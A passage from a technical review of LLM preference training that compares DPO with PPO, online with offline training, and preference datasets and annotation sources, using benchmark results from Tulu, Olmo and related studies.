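Two months before the Tulu comparison, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger advantage for PPO. On the programming contest problems of CodeContests, its 34B model solved 15.2% after supervised finetuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which made it write meaningless code. The gap was smaller on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied.

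They attribute DPO's weakness to distribution shift, a mismatch between the answers in the dataset and those the model would write itself. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and a third answer 0%, and the only pair in the data prefers the first answer to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, however the rest is split between the first and third. A policy that gives the first answer 10% and the third 90% therefore minimizes the loss. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out because the reference model never gives the third answer. Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so in practice the penalty only discourages such policies.

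An experiment with safety data supports the diagnosis. After DPO, only 55.4% of a 7B model's answers were safe. When Xu and colleagues first finetuned the model on safe answers from the same dataset, the figure rose to 71.8%. They then had the model write new answers, labelled these with a reward model, and ran DPO on them. After four rounds, 99.9% of answers were safe, about the same as with PPO, but they were much less helpful than PPO's.

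Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, isolated the effect of fresh answers by using DPO in both the offline and online runs. For the offline runs, they used a stored set of human preferences between summaries. For the online runs, they trained a reward model on the same preferences, had the policy write 25 summaries per prompt, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. The online runs performed clearly better, with the same loss, hyperparameters and number of updates.

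This is puzzling, because the reward model can't contain any information about human preferences that wasn't in the original pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two methods lead to the same policy. They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn the simpler task from limited data, and training against it narrows the search to policies that are optimal for a simple reward. This hypothesis held up best in their tests, but they don't claim to have proven it.

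They also found that a reward model much larger than the policy was no better at picking summaries than one of the same size. The Tulu best-of-16 results partly fit this finding. Moving from the 13B to the 70B UltraFeedback reward model raised the AlpacaEval 1 score by only one point, from 91.6 to 92.6, but raised BBH by almost ten, from 50.0 to 59.9. A larger reward model seems to help most on tasks where checking an answer takes reasoning.

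In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often Llama 3.1 8B generated new answers for its own training. They also tested GRPO, a method related to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no value model. One of their tests was Math500, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
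|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, answers from a model refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

DPO with answers generated during training did at least as well as GRPO, even when the answers were several updates old. The size of the AlpacaEval gap may be specific to this setup, which made about 47 passes over only 1,000 chat prompts in 1,500 updates, with offline DPO reusing the same answers on each pass. Online training also had a familiar drawback, as the model trained on chat alone fell from 47.4 to 35.0 on Math500.

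Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, but their results and the summary experiments together suggest that PPO did better in the Tulu study more because of online training than because of anything specific to PPO.

### Why Tulu 3 went back to DPO

Ai2 still used offline DPO for the next Tulu release. In an early test for *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback from an SFT model that averaged 55.7. DPO gave 55.2 and PPO 54.5 or 55.5, depending on β, so neither improved on the starting point. A version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the settings, a far larger difference than that between standard DPO and PPO.

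In a later comparison on newer data, PPO performed slightly worse than DPO. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (groups of GPUs) and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much compute. The team had not tuned the reward model and thought that more work might well improve PPO. But they knew from the 2024 study that a reward model's benchmark scores don't reliably predict PPO results, and repeated rounds of reward-model and PPO training would have taken a lot of compute. They chose length-normalized DPO because it needed less compute, and included some of the SFT model's own answers in the DPO training data.

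Tulu 3 kept PPO for a final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 10 if it is correct and 0 if not. The roughly 30,000 prompts were math problems and instructions with checkable constraints. For the 8B model, this stage raised GSM8k from 84.3 to 87.6, IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4, and the overall average from 64.4 to 64.8. For the 70B model, the average rose by only 0.1.

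In the 2024 study, a larger reward model had helped most on math, where a program can check answers without a reward model. Adding a reward model's scores to the verified reward made results noisier and lowered GSM8k accuracy. Over-optimization still occurred when a program checked the answers. As β fell and the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across all benchmarks usually dropped.

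## Which preference data and which prompts help

Ivison and colleagues picked the five datasets for their PPO experiments from a larger comparison. For that comparison, they trained Tulu 2 13B with DPO on each of fourteen preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately, and evaluated each model on the same eleven benchmarks.

### Fourteen datasets

In the table, "web" means the preferences come from votes on public forums, and "synthetic" means language models produced them. Each pair in PRM800k has a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem.

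| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tulu 2 13B after SFT) | | | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
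| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
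| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Truthfulness rose by up to 12.7 points and instruction following by up to 8.6. Factual knowledge hardly changed. All fourteen models scored between 54.7 and 55.7, compared with 55.4 for the starting model. Ivison and colleagues conclude that these datasets mostly improve chat abilities and style, and that models learn few new facts from them.

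Dataset size explains little of the ranking. HelpSteer nearly matched HH-RLHF, which is 17 times as large, and half a million pairs from SHP-2 raised the average by 0.1. But size can matter a lot within one dataset. Training on all 500,000 StackExchange pairs raised truthfulness to 67.4, while training on the 60,908 used in the PPO comparison left it at 56.2.

Synthetic data performed best, but only because of UltraFeedback and Nectar. The other three synthetic datasets did worse than HH-RLHF and HelpSteer, which people labeled. Wang (2025) points out in the doctoral dissertation *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* that the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. The comparison therefore ranks whole datasets and can't isolate the effect of human or AI judgments.

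The two versions of UltraFeedback come closer to a controlled test. Each answer has four aspect scores from GPT-4 and an overall score. Picking the pairs by the average of the four aspect scores gave 61.0, and picking them by the overall score gave 60.3. The per-aspect version did better by 2.1 points on reasoning and by 1.7 each on truthfulness and instruction following. The 0.7-point difference is weak evidence because each version had only one run, and the paper's two averages for the same PPO setup differ by 0.5. HelpSteer also averages several scores per answer and did well for its size, but it differs from the other datasets in too many ways to show whether averaging aspect scores helps.

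### Why Arena votes lowered safety

Chatbot Arena's 2024 votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, a larger drop than the 2023 votes caused. Without the safety tests, the 2023 votes would have ranked fourth of the fourteen datasets instead of thirteenth.

Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers "generally prefer more toxic completions". The safety score can't establish this, because it averages how often the model writes toxic text (ToxiGen) with whether it refuses the right requests (XSTest). Before DPO, the model scored 85.3 on XSTest and gave toxic answers to 1.7% of ToxiGen prompts. If toxicity had stayed the same, an XSTest score of about 18 would explain the safety score's whole fall to 58.1, and a model that had almost stopped refusing could score that low. Voters who dislike refusals but don't prefer toxic text could have caused this. The published results don't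 separate the two tests, and the team did not analyze the votes.

Later evidence points to the votes, not the prompts or answers. Wang reports on two reward models trained on the same Arena comparisons, one with the voters' labels and one with GPT-4's. On RewardBench's safety questions, the model trained on the voters' labels scored 36.3, which is worse than guessing, and the one trained on GPT-4's scored 69.4. But when the training data was HelpSteer2, which a professional vendor annotated under strict quality control, human labels led to a higher safety score than GPT-4's, 68.0 compared with 45.2.

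### Choosing between human and AI annotators

These reward models come from *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), a project by Wang, Lester James Miranda and others, which also forms a chapter of the dissertation. Its aim is to decide, for each comparison, whether a person or GPT-4 should label it. A dataset of *n* comparisons allows 2ⁿ allocations, and testing even one means training a reward model, so the team built a system to predict the results:

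1. They collected MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons. Four crowdworkers and GPT-4 labeled each one under the same guidelines, and 7,531 remained after the team removed ties.
2. They tagged each comparison with features such as its subject, its safety risk and the similarity of the two answers.
3. They made 200 versions of the dataset, each with a different allocation of human and GPT-4 labels, then trained a reward model on each version and measured its RewardBench score.
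4. They fitted a quadratic regression that predicts this score from the number of comparisons with each tag that went to humans.
5. For any new dataset, they simulate 500 allocations and use the one with the highest predicted score.

In cross-validation, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.61, so the predictions are useful but rough. The table gives RewardBench scores.

| Dataset | All human labels | All GPT-4 labels | Best mixture | Human share of mixture |
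|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 60.4 | 66.5 | 70.6 | 37% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.4 | 65.8 | 79.7 | 70% |
| AlpacaFarm | 55.0 | 60.9 | 66.8 | 67% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59.0 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 23% |

The mixtures won on RewardBench for all four datasets, but RewardBench is the test that the system learned to predict. When the reward models instead chose the best of 16 answers to ordinary benchmark questions, the mixture beat the better single source by 1.1 points on MultiPref and by 0.2 on both HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm, but lost by 1.1 on Chatbot Arena. With DPO, the mixtures differed only slightly, and Wang suspects that larger datasets are needed to see an effect.

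Human labels helped most when the two answers were moderately similar, the safety risk was moderate, or the request was moderately complex. They also helped on prompts that call for expert knowledge. Wang interprets this to mean that easy cases don't need a person and that the hardest ones may be as difficult for people as for models. The estimated gains are tiny, and the estimates are based on the assumption that each comparison contributes independently.

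In the research statement, Wang recommends this hybrid approach for future work with expert annotators, especially on complex tasks, where their labels are expensive. In the dissertation's last chapter, Wang wants developers to find the gaps in a model's abilities, collect data to fill them, and decide whether people or models should supply it, given the errors and biases of each. Wang also expects many tasks to become too complex for people to judge directly, and proposes automated verification that would combine fact-checking, tools and formal methods. Answers that pass would serve as positive examples and failures as penalties, as in the last stage of Tulu 3.

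### Good answers, or a clear gap between them

Ivison and colleagues also sorted the 17 models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers into three groups by GPT-4's average scores, and built a set of 10,000 prompts from each group. Training with DPO on the strong models' answers gave an average of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middling models and 57.5 for the weak ones. They infer that GPT-4's judgments matter more than the quality of the answers.

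The experiment supports only part of this. The strength of the answers made little difference, but GPT-4 judged all three sets, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing how answers were judged. The test that did compare two ways of judging, per-aspect and overall scores, found a difference of 0.7 points, about the same as the 0.8 between these groups. The weak models' average scores also covered a wider range (2.57 to 3.44) than the strong models' (4.12 to 4.50), so the weak pairs may have offered clearer contrasts.

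The team also split the dataset by the source of its prompts and found averages from 56.7 to 58.9. The subsets ranged from 811 to 20,939 prompts, so this apparently larger effect may partly reflect their size. Between sources of similar size, the averages differed by only 0.5 points (UltraChat and Evol-Instruct) and 1.0 point (FLAN v2 and ShareGPT).

The smallest subset consists of 811 TruthfulQA prompts, although a footnote in the same paper describes a version of UltraFeedback without them. The six subsets add up to 63,966 prompts, one fewer than the original UltraFeedback, while the main experiments used 60,908, so the team probably drew the subsets from the original and trained the main models on the cleaned version. If so, the main truthfulness gains don't come from having seen the test questions. Training on the 811 prompts alone slightly lowered truthfulness, from 56.6 to 55.7, though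 such a small set may have had little effect either way.

Ivison later helped to test the effect of the gap between answers directly. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a pair of answers can improve a model even if both are worse than what the model would write itself, as long as one is better than the other. In a toy experiment, a Llama model wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. Finetuning it on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, while DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1.

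They then replaced Tulu 3's preference data, which had cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o annotation. In their version, the chosen answer always came from a 3B Qwen model and the rejected answer from a 1.5B one, with no judge. DPO raised the SFT model's average from 57.2 to 63.0 with the Tulu 3 data, to 63.4 with the small models' answers, and to 62.9 when GPT-4o labeled those same small-model pairs. Careful judgments therefore did not improve the average here, as long as the chosen answers were usually better. GPT-4o agreed with preferring the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time.

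Across 21 datasets built from Qwen models of different sizes, results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then leveled off. Gains were smaller when the chosen answers came from a model much weaker than the one being trained. Pairing a 72B model's answers with those of a 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching it to avoid good answers in those cases.

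Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put more weight on the chosen answers. In their experiments, better chosen answers consistently helped, even with the gap held constant, while changing the rejected ones made little difference. They also show that if chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

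$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β is 1, the policy reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers, so Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen answers. But when the rejected answers are worse than the reference model's own, the same formula allows the policy to become much better than the chosen answers. On GSM8k, the Tulu 3 SFT model solved 76.0% of problems, Llama 3.2 3B 75.7% and Llama 3.2 1B 44.4%. If every answer is either right or wrong and β is 1, training the SFT model to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's multiplies its odds of a right answer by 3.9, which raises its accuracy above 90%. Geng and colleagues got 81.5% in their experiment, a smaller gain but still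 higher than both models that supplied the answers. The real disagreement is over how much it helps to improve chosen answers that are already as good as the model's own.

Ai2 used this approach in *Olmo 3* (2025), its next generation of fully open models. For the reasoning models, the team paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts, about a sixth of them from UltraFeedback. Further finetuning on Qwen3 32B's answers made Olmo worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 32B Olmo model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 75.8 to 81.9. The model's IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

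For the models without long reasoning, the team combined such pairs with judge-scored ones. Geng and Lambert (2026) write in *Research in the Wild* that they deliberately included weak models in the pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one. They also found that the better of two SFT models could be far worse than the other after DPO. The 2024 ranking of fourteen datasets used a single SFT model, so it might look different with another one.

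### Prompts for PPO

PPO can also use prompts without preference data. To test whether such prompts could improve one skill, Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on questions from GSM8k's training set, on math prompts from other sources, and on random UltraFeedback prompts. The best run used GSM8k questions and a 70B reward model, and raised GSM8k accuracy from 46% to 62%. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the GSM8k questions, since PPO with a 70B reward model had already reached 58% when trained on the full set of UltraFeedback prompts. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, PPO did worse on either set of math prompts than on UltraFeedback prompts, probably because the reward model scored answers to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately.

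The team then tried to improve math and coding without losing other skills. They used Tulu 2 70B to label prompts from UltraFeedback and two collections of real chatbot conversations by topic. They then added 20,000 math and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback's and sampled 60,908 from the combined set. The overall average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models, while some math and coding scores rose and others fell. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already diverse enough.

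On Llama 3 8B, the same mixture lowered the average score from 65.8 to 58.9, below the model's 61.3 before preference training. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The paper describes this as the same trend as on Llama 2, where the drop was 0.4 points, and does not explain the difference. The reward model, built on Llama 2, may have scored Llama 3's answers to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately, or this single run may have gone wrong. Lambert wrote in Interconnects at the time that early attempts to use PPO on other base models had been less successful.

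### Ranking the four components

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This ranking matches the gains they got from adding the components one after another on Llama 2, but it doesn't match the gains on Llama 3.

| Setup | Llama 2 13B | Change | Llama 3 8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 | | 61.3 | |
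| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +4.2 | 64.1 | +2.8 |
| PPO instead of DPO | 62.2 | +1.2 | 64.9 | +0.8 |
| 70B reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 | 65.8 | +0.9 |
| More math and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 | 58.9 | −6.9 |

The 4.2 points for data include the benefit of doing any preference training. Lambert's summary in Interconnects excludes that benefit by starting from DPO on HH-RLHF, which leaves 2.9 points for the switch to UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback leads Nectar, the best of the other datasets, by 1.8 points. Both figures are larger than PPO's gain of 1.2 points.

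The team also tried fourteen datasets but only two algorithms, which made an outstanding result more likely among the datasets. Comparing average differences is fairer, and by that measure the choice of data still matters more than the choice of algorithm. Two of the fourteen datasets picked at random differ by 2.5 points on average, or 1.6 without the two Arena sets, while PPO and DPO differ by 0.7 on the same data.

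The order of the other three is less certain. The team measured each component's gain after adopting the best earlier choices, so adding the components in another order could give different numbers. On Llama 3, the larger reward model helped slightly more than PPO did, and changing the prompts had the largest effect of all, but it lowered performance.

Lambert draws an "in-between-the-lines" finding from the study, that variants of an algorithm normally differ less than popular datasets do. Lambert had in mind the seven DPO loss functions that one popular library offered. The study tested only standard DPO, but it cites other comparisons in which the variants performed similarly. Settings can matter more than the choice of variant. In the Tulu 3 tests, tuning alone changed the performance of length-normalized DPO by more than the gap between the best and worst of the fourteen datasets.
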